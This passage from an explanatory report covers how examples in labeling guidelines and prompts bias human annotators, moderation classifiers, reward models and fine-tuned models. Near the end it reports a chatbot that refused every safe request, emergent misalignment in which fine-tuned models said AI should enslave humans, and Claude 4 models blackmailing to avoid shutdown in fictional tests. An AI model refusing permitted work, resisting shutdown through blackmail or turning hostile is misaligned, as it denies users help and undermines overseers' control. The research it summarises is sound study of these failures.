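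### Workers who write the items

Some workers don't judge material but write it, such as questions to test language models or sample answers that a chatbot learns from. Examples can affect them differently than raters, because a writer can copy an example's form as well as its verdict.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "instruction bias" for crowdworkers' tendency to reproduce patterns from the examples in their instructions. The paper studied 14 sets of questions used to test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with an average of about eight examples. For each set, the researchers identified the most common wording in the examples and searched for it in the workers' questions. On average, this wording appeared in about 73% of the examples and about 61% of the workers' questions.

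One part of MC-TACO, a set of questions about time, asks how long events last. All three examples in its instructions began with "how long," and 87.6% of the collected questions used the same pattern, although there are other ways to ask about duration, such as "What is the duration of...". Quoref tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a text refers to. About 36% of the examples in its instructions used the pattern "What is the name...", compared with about 59% of the questions workers wrote.

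The same thing happened in four other sets. All five had at least seven examples and one had 18, so more examples do not prevent the problem if many of them are alike.

The averages need some caution because several of the patterns are very broad. In SciQA, a set of science questions, the dominant pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "does," and many English questions would start this way whatever the instructions contained. The narrower patterns in MC-TACO and Quoref are better evidence of copying. Copying cannot easily explain the results for ROPES, a reading test, where the dominant pattern appears in 43% of the examples and 74% of the questions used to train models, but only 21% of those used to test them.

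Parmar and colleagues tested whether a narrow pattern might be common because it is the natural way to ask. They had ten graduate students write five questions for each of the two tasks, with or without the examples.

| Task | Dominant pattern with examples | Without examples | Different patterns with examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (event duration) | 68% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
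| Quoref | 32% | 8% | 5 | 9 |

"How long" was common even without examples, so it probably dominates MC-TACO partly because it is common in ordinary English. But examples raised its share by 30 percentage points and cut the number of patterns from ten to four. Ten students are a small sample, and questions by the same person are likely to be similar. Still, because the rest of the task stayed the same, the comparison is the best evidence that the examples narrowed what people wrote.

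A single word in the instructions may be enough to skew the data people produce. In *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Hansen and Søgaard (2021) examined conversations in which trained assistants asked people about their preferences. The guidelines used the word "like," which then became overrepresented in the conversations. A model trained on these conversations scored 5.3 percentage points lower when the researchers replaced "like" with a phrase with the same meaning. In a second set of conversations, the order of the instructions affected what people produced.

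Suppose a company asks writers for sample replies to joke requests on the musicians' forum, and every acceptable example in the guideline makes fun of an instrument's volume. The writers might produce a thousand harmless jokes about loud accordions. Each reply would pass a check against the guideline, but a chatbot trained on these replies would learn little about jokes on any other subject.

One remedy is to keep changing the examples. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini et al., 2025) collected 4,789 national stereotypes from 83 people in 15 countries to test language models for bias. Each participant saw a stereotype, rated how well known it was in their region and could add others. New entries went into the pool that later participants saw, and the system favored entries about a participant's own country or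 similar ones.

About 29.7% of the entries in LACES had no close equivalent in five comparable datasets. For the other datasets, the figure ranged from 10.9% to 27.8%. Ivetta and colleagues hypothesize that fixed examples may have led earlier contributors toward the most familiar stereotypes. However, HESEIA, the dataset with the 27.8% figure, used fixed examples. It also drew on Latin American communities, so the choice of contributors may matter more than the examples. LACES took much less work to collect, about 300 hours compared with about 8,535 for HESEIA.

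Language models now write some of this material as well. In SeeGULL, another dataset in the comparison, models proposed the stereotypes and people from around the world checked them. About 19.6% of its entries were unique, a smaller share than in the two Latin American datasets but a larger one than in the other three. A developer who gives a model a few seed examples and asks for thousands more could get the same narrowing as in Quoref. The LACES comparison can neither confirm this nor rule it out, because it does not show what the models would have written from different examples.

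### Scores on and off the pattern

Narrow examples also affect how good a model appears to be. If workers write both the training and test questions after reading the same examples, a model can score well by learning the pattern. Parmar and colleagues tested this on seven of their question sets by scoring models separately on questions with and without the dominant pattern. They used F1, which measures how closely a model's answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

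The table averages the six sets on which they tested both a smaller and a larger version of T5, a language model from Google.

| Model | Training questions | Score on the pattern | Score off the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5 | Pattern only | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| Larger T5 | Pattern only | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Smaller T5 | All | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| Larger T5 | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The gap was widest in the seventh set, DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers. The researchers used a different model for this set. After training only on questions with the dominant pattern, such as "how many yards," the model scored 75.7 on questions with that pattern and 31.8 on questions without it.

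In DROP, the model did worse on questions off the pattern because it had lacked practice with them, not because they were harder. After training on all the questions, it scored 78.9 on them and 76.0 on questions that followed the pattern. In Quoref, a gap remained even after full training, with the smaller T5 scoring 86.7 on questions that followed the pattern and 73.1 on the others. Those other questions may be harder, or the model may still have lacked practice with them, since the pattern dominated the full training set too.

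Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias. The T5 results support this, but the results for BART, which they also tested in two sizes, are mixed. After training on the pattern only, the smaller BART scored about 28% lower on questions outside the pattern, and the larger one about 22% lower. After full training, the gap was about 10% for both. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems. The effect on human writers does not depend on which model is used later, and a test set with few unusual questions is still a poor measure of how a model handles them.

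Good examples can also be narrow. The three "how long" questions in MC-TACO probably explained clearly what the researchers wanted, and they would have helped a rater decide whether a question was about duration. They did harm because workers used them as models for writing. A company that gives the same guideline to raters and writers may need a wider range of examples for the writers, even if the raters are doing well.

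### Following a doubtful verdict

Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary dataset which labels a wrong example caused. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually do not record which part of a guideline they relied on, and it proposes a method in which they record it with each label. This would help trace errors, but annotators could still choose a label first and then look for a guideline that fits it.

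An experiment could avoid the problem by giving two groups the same guideline with one verdict reversed. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a related experiment with suggested labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people on tasks with several plausible answers, and showed some of these people labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but people felt more confident and often adopted the suggested label, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models scored higher when graded against the labels from people who saw suggestions.

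The suggestions were not deliberately wrong, and they were about the item the person was judging. A worked example is about a different item, so raters have to decide whether it applies, and it probably influences them less. Still, the experiment shows that people readily accept someone else's verdict when the right answer is debatable.

The dog experiment comes closer to a wrong worked example. In one version of the task, the question was "Is there a dog in this image?" and the examples included a similar animal, such as a wolf or a fox, with the verdict "yes." The researchers intended this, but to the workers it would have looked the same as a mistake by someone who confused wolves with dogs.

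In an experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, workers given no examples labeled 37% of the wolves, foxes and similar animals as dogs. The figure was 44% for workers given pictures of the ambiguous cases, 74% for those given only the name of each category and its verdict, and 48% for those given both the name and the picture. Each percentage comes from a few dozen judgments at most, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

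Workers much more readily extended the verdict that a robot dog is not a dog, which they applied to every stuffed toy. That verdict fits the ordinary meaning of "dog", whereas the verdict that wolves are dogs contradicts it. Pradhan and colleagues suggest instead that the figures for wolves and foxes were low because workers need some knowledge of animals to tell the species apart. But if plausibility is the reason, raters will resist an obviously wrong example more than a believable one. The results for category names also point to a particular danger in written reasons, because "wolves count as dogs" covers every wolf, whereas a rater can treat a picture of one wolf with the wrong verdict as an exception.

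## Tests of language models that read examples in a prompt

Researchers can test how a wrong example affects a language model by changing a label in the prompt, which takes a few seconds, then running the same posts again and counting how many verdicts change. Many have done so since 2022, mostly on short classification tasks and rarely with a content policy in the prompt. None of the researchers who worked with annotators deliberately put a wrong verdict in the instructions.

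### A policy and its examples in one prompt

Here is a moderation prompt for the musicians' forum, with a mistake in the third example:

> **Task:** Label the post "acceptable" or "unacceptable." Reply with one word.
> **Rule:** Posts must not demean a group of people. Jokes about instruments are acceptable.
> **Example 1:** "Drummers are all thieves." Unacceptable.
> **Example 2:** "The bagpipes sound like a goose in a lift." Acceptable.
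> **Example 3:** "Accordion players are too dim to learn a real instrument." Acceptable.
> **Post:** "Trombonists can't count to five."

The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, given everything in the prompt. In the simplest setup, the software compares two of these probabilities and records the label with the higher one:

P("acceptable" | rule, examples, post) and P("unacceptable" | rule, examples, post)

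The rule and Example 1 support "unacceptable," but Example 3, the closest match to the post, supports "acceptable." No separate step checks the examples against the rule, so the result depends on how the model's training leads it to weigh them. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and may detect the contradiction there.

Such a prompt is easy to edit, but Palla and colleagues (2025) warn in *Policy-as-Prompt* that a policy can lose accuracy when converted into a prompt, and that models are sensitive to a prompt's structure and formatting. If the forum moved Example 3 to a different line while correcting it, it could accidentally change other verdicts. A general-purpose chatbot also follows its developer's instructions, which take priority over the forum's. Partly for this reason, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that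 policy prompts are not stable enough without thorough evaluation and other safeguards.

### The early dispute over wrong labels

The first large test suggested that wrong labels hardly matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 datasets that included hate speech detection. Most prompts had 16 examples and little or no description of the task. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification tasks. Even examples with only wrong labels produced better scores than no examples, although one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10% in classification.

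Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when the models chose labels directly, as in the forum prompt. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the models what kind of text to expect and which labels they could choose from.

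Random labels are a mild test, however. In a task with two labels, about half of them will be correct by chance.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages concealed large differences between tasks. On a set of posts from a white supremacist forum, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower when every label was wrong than when every label was right. The researchers then fitted a straight line to results from 17 datasets:

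accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × (percentage of examples with correct labels)

The slope b₁ was about 0.31 on average and 0.815 for the hate speech posts. In a prompt with 16 examples, one wrong label lowers the percentage of correct labels by 6.25 points. The line therefore predicts a loss of about 2 points of accuracy on average and 5 points on the hate speech posts. These estimates for a single error are rough because the line also had to fit prompts in which most labels were wrong.

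Part of the hate speech result may come from the dataset's uneven mix of labels. One label is much more common than the other, so reversing the labels also reversed their proportions in the prompt. When Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label on this and similar datasets, the effect was smaller but still substantial. They also found that correct labels mattered less when the prompt described the task in more detail, which suggests that a written policy gives some protection against a wrong example.

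In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with 16 examples per label, for tasks that included hate speech detection. They reversed a growing share of the example labels, up to all of them. They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that learned the reversed labels would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them reversed. A model that followed the examples perfectly would have scored 9.7%.

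Smaller models' accuracy changed much less and often stayed at or above the level of guessing. They apparently labeled posts by the ordinary meaning of the words, whatever the examples showed. Training a model to follow instructions had a similar effect in one family. Google's PaLM fell to 31% accuracy with all labels reversed, while Flan-PaLM, which had this training, never fell below guessing. But text-davinci-002 had also been trained this way, so the training does not prevent this drop in every model.

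The order and mix of examples can affect a model's answers even when all the labels are right. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3's accuracy could range from near chance to near the best known results, depending on the prompt's format, the choice of examples and their order. The model favored answers that came near the end of the prompt. In the forum prompt, two of the three examples, including the last, are labeled "acceptable," so a model might let the trombonist post through without comparing it to the accordion post.

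Zhao and colleagues corrected for a model's bias toward certain labels. They gave the model a meaningless input such as "N/A," measured the probability it assigned to each label, and adjusted its outputs so that every label was equally likely for that input. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Giving every example the same label can make a model much less accurate, at least if the model is small. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight short descriptions labeled "dog" or "cat" and then asked about a dog. With a balanced mix of labels, the models were right 51% to 86% of the time. With eight "cat" labels, none was right more than 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. These six models had not been trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had been,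 still lost 18 points of accuracy when Liu used its normal chat format. A guideline that illustrates a rule only with violations is therefore a risk even if every verdict is correct.

### Why the results differ

A model can choose a label using what it already knows about words like "hateful" or using the examples in the prompt. Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they differed in how useful each source was.

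A model that already understands a task can ignore a wrong example. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) removed that possibility by making models work out a hidden arithmetic operation, or the meanings of invented words, from up to eight examples. One wrong example lowered scores by an average of 16 points and by as many as 58, a much larger loss than Yoo's average slope would suggest. In the arithmetic task, when the wrong example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the wrong example's rule 81% of the time. The position of the wrong example also affected the results, although every example was equally informative.

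Content policies include some rules that a model can apply from what it already knows and others that depend on information in the prompt. A model can recognize "Drummers are all thieves" as an insult without help, so a wrong example would have to overcome that knowledge. But it can't know on its own whether a particular forum treats "squeezers" as a friendly nickname or a slur, so one wrong entry might be enough to make it misjudge the word.

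The pattern of errors also matters, because random labels give a model no other rule to learn, whereas fully reversed labels teach a consistent opposite rule. *When Context Misleads* (2026) introduces a benchmark with examples that agree with one another but teach the wrong rule. In a guideline, a typing mistake in one verdict is like a random error. But an author who misunderstood the policy might write ten examples that all support the same misunderstanding, and a capable model would probably learn it.

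Model size predicts whether a model will adopt reversed labels less reliably than it seemed to in 2023. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) again found that small models could not. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with little more than a billion parameters learned some reversed labels, such as "non-hate" in place of "hate." Jiao's models were also small, and one bad example was enough to mislead them.

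### When the rule and the examples disagree

The early experiments gave models little or no written instruction that the examples could contradict. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with examples that conflicted with an instruction. In each conversation, a user told the model how to answer every question, for example by always replying "USA." The researchers inserted 1 to 50 answers attributed to the model that broke this instruction, such as by replying "EU," and recorded the model's next answer.

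Averaged over all conversation lengths, the models followed the instruction in 27% of tests with a fixed answer and 43% of tests that required a longer answer, such as a translation. Most models still followed the instruction after one contradicting answer, but after three, fewer than half followed it most of the time in the fixed-answer tests. Average rates in the fixed-answer tests ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, and general ability did not explain the differences between models.

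Camassa and Shiller ran two of the models with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each followed the instruction.

| Model | Fixed answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B, reasoning | 68% | 60% |

Reasoning helped both models a great deal but did not make either reliable. In one test, Hermes-4 worked out that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU." In another, it was told to translate questions into Russian, but the conversation already contained 43 French translations, and it concluded that the user had probably meant French. This was a mistake, but the inference is reasonable if examples are evidence of what the rule's writer meant. A human rater might make the same inference from a guideline with 43 examples that contradict a one-sentence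 rule.

Moderation models often answer with one word, and misleading examples affected one-word answers especially strongly. In a follow-up test, models had to label each question "science" or "humanities," but all the earlier answers were "economics." Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 17% of the time, Gemma-3 27B 20%, and Llama 3.3 70B 93%. GPT-5.2 did much better, at 79% and 94%, when asked to write a few sentences on a set topic. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to the greater variety of the longer answers, since a model can easily copy a word it has seen many times in the same place.

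A company might therefore get better verdicts by having the model write a short explanation before the label. This is untested for content policies that contain wrong examples, and *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that explicit reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, partly because they attend less to the specific requirements.

The content of the rule also affected the results. With fixed answers, models followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that fitted its training 87% of the time and those that did not 6% of the time, including instructions to make true and false statements about the shape of the earth. A wrong example may therefore have the most influence when it agrees with a model's usual standards and the company's rule does not. If a forum allows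 crude jokes that a model would normally reject, one example mistakenly labelled "unacceptable" might be enough to make the model reject them again.

These tests probably overstate the danger from a single bad example, because all the earlier answers contradicted the instruction and looked like the model's own behavior. A guideline normally includes correct examples too, and presents all its examples as cases to learn from. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) comes closer to that situation by giving a model a new definition for a word and then one sentence that uses the word. The sentence could contradict the definition directly or relate to it in other ways, and the model's response depended on that relationship.

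On this evidence, a reasoning model will usually follow a clear rule over one contradicting example, but many consistent examples can override the rule. The models Camassa and Shiller tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, and better reasoning may have reduced the problem since.

### When examples lower accuracy

Accurate examples can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news classification but 3.4 points on legal text. Of the ten models with valid results, two lost accuracy on the legal text, and one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, also lost accuracy on the news. Llama was the best model in Camassa and Shiller's fixed-answer tests, so resisting misleading examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will benefit from accurate ones.

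Examples can also make reasoning models less accurate. *Absurd World* (2026) set models problems in deliberately strange versions of the real world. DeepSeek-R1 solved all of them without examples and between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules of the world. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while Qwen 2.5 72B remained nearly perfect.

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) found that some models sorted software requirements less accurately when the prompt had too many examples, and that the best number of examples differed from model to model. But *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that in three small models that handle both images and text, the first example alone caused 86% to 100% of the total loss in performance. Using fewer examples would not have helped those models much.

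Examples are still useful when the prompt states no rule. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy on a pattern-finding task after 32 examples, even with its reasoning switched off. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that examples can also help reasoning models by keeping them from overthinking easy problems. Examples may help most when they supply something the model could not get from the rule or its own knowledge. A company can check this by running its policy through the model with and without examples.

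### Tests on real moderation decisions

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks like labeling news or telling dogs from cats. The best test on an actual content policy is by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labeled each one themselves under Bluesky's policy. They gave models either about 3,000 words of policy text or a set of Bluesky's earlier decisions. Bluesky does not publish the detailed rules for its human moderators, so part of the policy text came from the company that supplies its automated moderation.

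The examples were ten posts for each of Bluesky's nine main labels, such as "rude" or "threat," and ten safe posts. Majumdar and colleagues chose the posts for each label in three ways: at random, by how typical they were of the label, or by how similar they were to the post under review. Typical examples worked best. The table compares them with the full policy text on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, recall is the share of rule-breaking posts the model flagged, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

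| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy text | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy text | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy text | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Gemini 3.5 did about equally well with either kind of guidance. With examples, the other two models caught more violations but also flagged more harmless posts. Only 2.7% of the random posts, about 27, broke the rules, so the rise in Gemma 4's recall means it caught roughly seven more of them.

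The most similar examples produced much worse results, because the models flagged too many posts, often as "rude." This is surprising, since similar cases should be more informative than distant ones. The way the researchers built the sets is the likely reason. The similar examples all came from posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the safe ones came from posts by verified organizations such as news media and universities. A harmless but sarcastic post would therefore appear next to the most similar rude posts on the network, with no harmless sarcasm for comparison. In the exemplar model, every nearby example would then be a violation.

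*Case as Judge* (2026) reported the opposite result with similar cases. It sorted content into categories including hate, violence and safe content. For hate, precision was 50.9% without examples, 65.4% with a fixed set of examples and 88.0% with a method that retrieves 16 earlier cases and lets them vote. The vote could be for "safe," so the earlier cases must have included safe ones, which may be why the method avoided the problem in the Bluesky test.

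Some of the Bluesky examples were probably mislabeled. When Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled as violations, they considered 16.3% of them safe. If their randomly chosen examples had the same error rate, about 15 of the 90 posts presented as violations in a prompt would have been safe by the researchers' own standard. Typical examples may have worked better partly because they contained fewer of these errors. The experiment was not designed to test this, and the typical and random sets differed in other ways.

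Majumdar and colleagues tested policy text and examples as alternatives, so their results cannot show which a model would follow if the two disagreed. A direct test would reverse the verdict on one example, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and check whether the model's labels change mainly on posts similar to that example.

### Examples near the boundary

OpenAI released two models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that classify content under whatever policy a developer puts in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the models reason from the policy text instead of learning from many labeled examples, and developers can review that reasoning. If the prompt contains a wrong example, the reasoning may show that the model relied on it, though a model's reasoning and its answer can differ, as in the Hermes-4 case.

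*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a guide to these models, still recommends including examples in policies. It suggests four sections: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what is and is not a violation, and brief examples of borderline cases, both violating and acceptable. It compares such a policy to labeling guidelines for expert annotators. For the musicians' forum, a good pair of examples would be "Accordion players are too dim to learn a real instrument," marked unacceptable, and "The accordion is too loud for any room," marked acceptable.

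Guideline authors have good reason to choose boundary cases as examples. Examples of unclear images usually helped Pradhan's annotators more than random ones, and a pair with opposite verdicts prevents the one-sidedness that hurt models in Liu's tests and probably in the Bluesky test. But authors are also most likely to choose a wrong verdict on boundary cases, and least likely to notice it. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 labeled some posts as rude that another model, Qwen 3.5, labeled as safe. Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. An example could settle such a case for the models, but somebody would first have to decide what the policy means.

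Models also make many mistakes when they apply written policies. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that, on a test with multiple policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. An internal OpenAI model did best, with 52.2%. These scores do not separate the effect of the examples from that of the rules, so they cannot show how different examples would have changed the results.

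OpenAI also publishes policy prompts for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. Developers can use them with gpt-oss-safeguard or other reasoning models and adapt them to their own services. Sharing prompts saves work and lets many people examine the same text, but a wrong example in one prompt could cause the same mistake in many unrelated products. OpenAI's correction would not reach developers who had already copied the old version.

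## Models trained on example answers and on labels

Correcting a guideline does not correct a model already trained on it, because training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The harm from a wrong example depends partly on whether it reached the weights through raters' labels, sample answers or the policy text itself.

### Scattered errors and patterned errors

For each post in training, a classifier estimates the probability that the post is unacceptable, and the training software changes the weights slightly to bring that estimate closer to the rater's label. After thousands of posts, the estimate for any common kind of post ends up near the share of such posts that raters labeled unacceptable. The wrong accordion entry in the musicians' forum guideline can affect the classifier only by changing that share.

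Scattered slips change it less than one might expect. Suppose raters who made no slips would label a share s of some kind of post unacceptable, and each label then flips with probability e. The share in the training data is

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = e + (1 − 2e)s

If e is 0.2, a share of 90% falls to 74% and a share of 10% rises to 26%. Both stay on the same side of 50%, as they would with any e below 0.5, so a classifier with enough data can still learn the correct boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content.

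If raters mislabel posts at random with probability e = 0.2, about 2,000 of 10,000 labels will be wrong. If they instead make no random errors but accept 160 of the 200 posts that insult musicians' intelligence because of the accordion entry, only 1.6% of all labels will be wrong. The classifier will still learn to accept this kind of insult, because 80% of the examples of it are labeled "acceptable."

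Image classifiers can tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained models to recognize handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. Accuracy stayed above 90%. A random label is right one time in ten, so the correct digit was still the most common label for each kind of image, outnumbering each wrong digit by about 11 to 10. When a worked example is wrong, the correct label can stop being the most common one for posts that resemble the example.

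Some common ways of cleaning labels make a systematic error worse. If 80% of raters follow the accordion entry and the company takes a majority vote of five for each post, about 94% of the final labels will be wrong. Because the classifier tends to treat similar posts alike, correct labels on "Drummers are all thieves" may make it more likely to label the accordion post correctly, or wrong labels on the accordion post may lead it to mislabel other insults.

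### What raters did where OpenAI's instructions were silent

A reward model learns from raters' comparisons in much the same way, and OpenAI has documented a case in which a gap in the raters' instructions affected a chatbot through its reward model. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) asked experienced raters to produce four answers to each of several thousand prompts and score them from 1 to 7. Some prompts asked for harmful material, and a perfect refusal earned a 7. Others only looked risky, such as a request to classify a hateful text, and the chatbot was supposed to help with those.

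The instructions told raters to collect varied answers but did not specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal as an example of a bad answer. Only a third did. As a result, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The reward model gave a needless refusal almost the same score as a helpful answer, and the first chatbot that OpenAI trained with it had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation set.

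This happened even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The other 99% probably did little to prevent it because it contained no requests for potentially unsafe content, so it had no examples of how to treat prompts that looked dangerous. As with the forum's 200 posts, the result depended on the balance of examples within a small area.

This could happen even if every label was correct. A refusal of a harmful request deserves a high score, and raters had no instruction to write bad refusals of safe requests. This is the same skewed selection described earlier, but here it arose in the raters' work because the instructions didn't specify the proportions. Mu and colleagues corrected the skew by replacing one imperfect answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. They also had to use concrete examples to explain to raters what they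 meant by "diverse" answers.

In another of their experiments, raters filled a gap with their own assumptions. When users mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries. A worked example with a user in Brazil might have prevented this. An example with an American user and an American number, but no explanation, could have made the problem worse.

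### Replacing raters with rules

Mu and colleagues proposed a method that skips the comparisons raters would otherwise make. They split the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language." A language model reads each of the chatbot's answers during training and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The training software then adds these probabilities to the reward model's score:

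total reward = reward model score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₙpₙ

Each p is a probability and each w is a weight that determines how much the statement counts. If the weight on judgmental language were −2, an answer with a 90% probability of being judgmental would lose 1.8 points. The software sets the weights so that answers the policy ranks higher get higher totals.

Researchers on the team compared the resulting chatbot with two others, without knowing which model had written each answer. The raters' labels in this test are the corrected ones.

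| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and raters' safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even after the correction, the chatbot that learned from raters refused about 15% of safe requests. The chatbot trained with the rules did nearly as well as the helpfulness-only model on safe requests and gave fewer unsafe answers. The rules also reduced excessive refusals by 10% in a chatbot whose reward model had learned from outdated safety data. This is direct evidence that old labels can make a model keep following an old standard, although the experiment does not isolate the effect of old worked examples.

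This method still uses a few worked examples in the prompts that instruct the grading model. The researchers adjusted these prompts until the grades matched their own labels on a set of 518 answers. An error in one prompt could affect the score of every answer the chatbot gives during training, and there are no raters who might overlook the error or disagree with it. The largest grading model agreed with the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, but a grader that copied a mistake in those labels would be counted as correct.

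Errors in a grading prompt are at least quicker to fix than errors in human labels. Changing the prompt changes all later grades, whereas Mu and colleagues note that a company may have to discard human labels and collect them again. Either way, the company has to retrain the chatbot.

### Sample answers that teach too much or too little

A label contains very little information, often a single word. A sample answer contains much more, and fine-tuning treats all of it as something to imitate. For each word in the answer, the software calculates the probability the model gave to that word, then changes the weights to make it more likely. The quantity it reduces is

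loss = −Σ log P(next word | prompt, earlier words of the answer)

The training loss covers every word of the answer, so the model learns a sample answer's tone, length and assumptions along with its verdict. If writers use the incorrect accordion entry as a pattern for a thousand jokes about stupid accordionists, the model trains on the same mistake a thousand times. Good jokes about instruments can weaken the effect, unless the same narrow examples shaped those too.

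The model may also learn something more general than the writers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

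The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users said they needed the code for a computer security class. The model fine-tuned on this version did not become hostile, so the code alone cannot explain the hostility. A plausible explanation is that training on unexplained sabotage makes a model more likely to act as a malicious character would, whereas a request for a class gives the same code a harmless purpose.

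Other researchers have reproduced the effect with material closer to what a content guideline covers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, in models as small as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore an affected model's behavior.

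The effect varies widely between test questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The damage therefore depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. They also tried different learning schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well and kept the model better aligned in general, but found no strong example.

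An ordinary mistake in a guideline influences a model much less than these datasets do. Betley's training answers were all harmful in the same way, while a wrong entry would usually affect a small part of a mostly correct collection. The mistake would also tend to look reasonable, like the insecure code for a class, so a model might learn the wrong verdict on accordion jokes without becoming hostile elsewhere. A company can't rely on screening to catch the more serious cases. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass it.

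Models can also generalize too little from good examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for example to avoid being shut down. In the tests, the models worked on their own with tools such as email, but nearly all of their training on avoiding harm had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that the models had too few relevant examples and fell back on what they had learned from their original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

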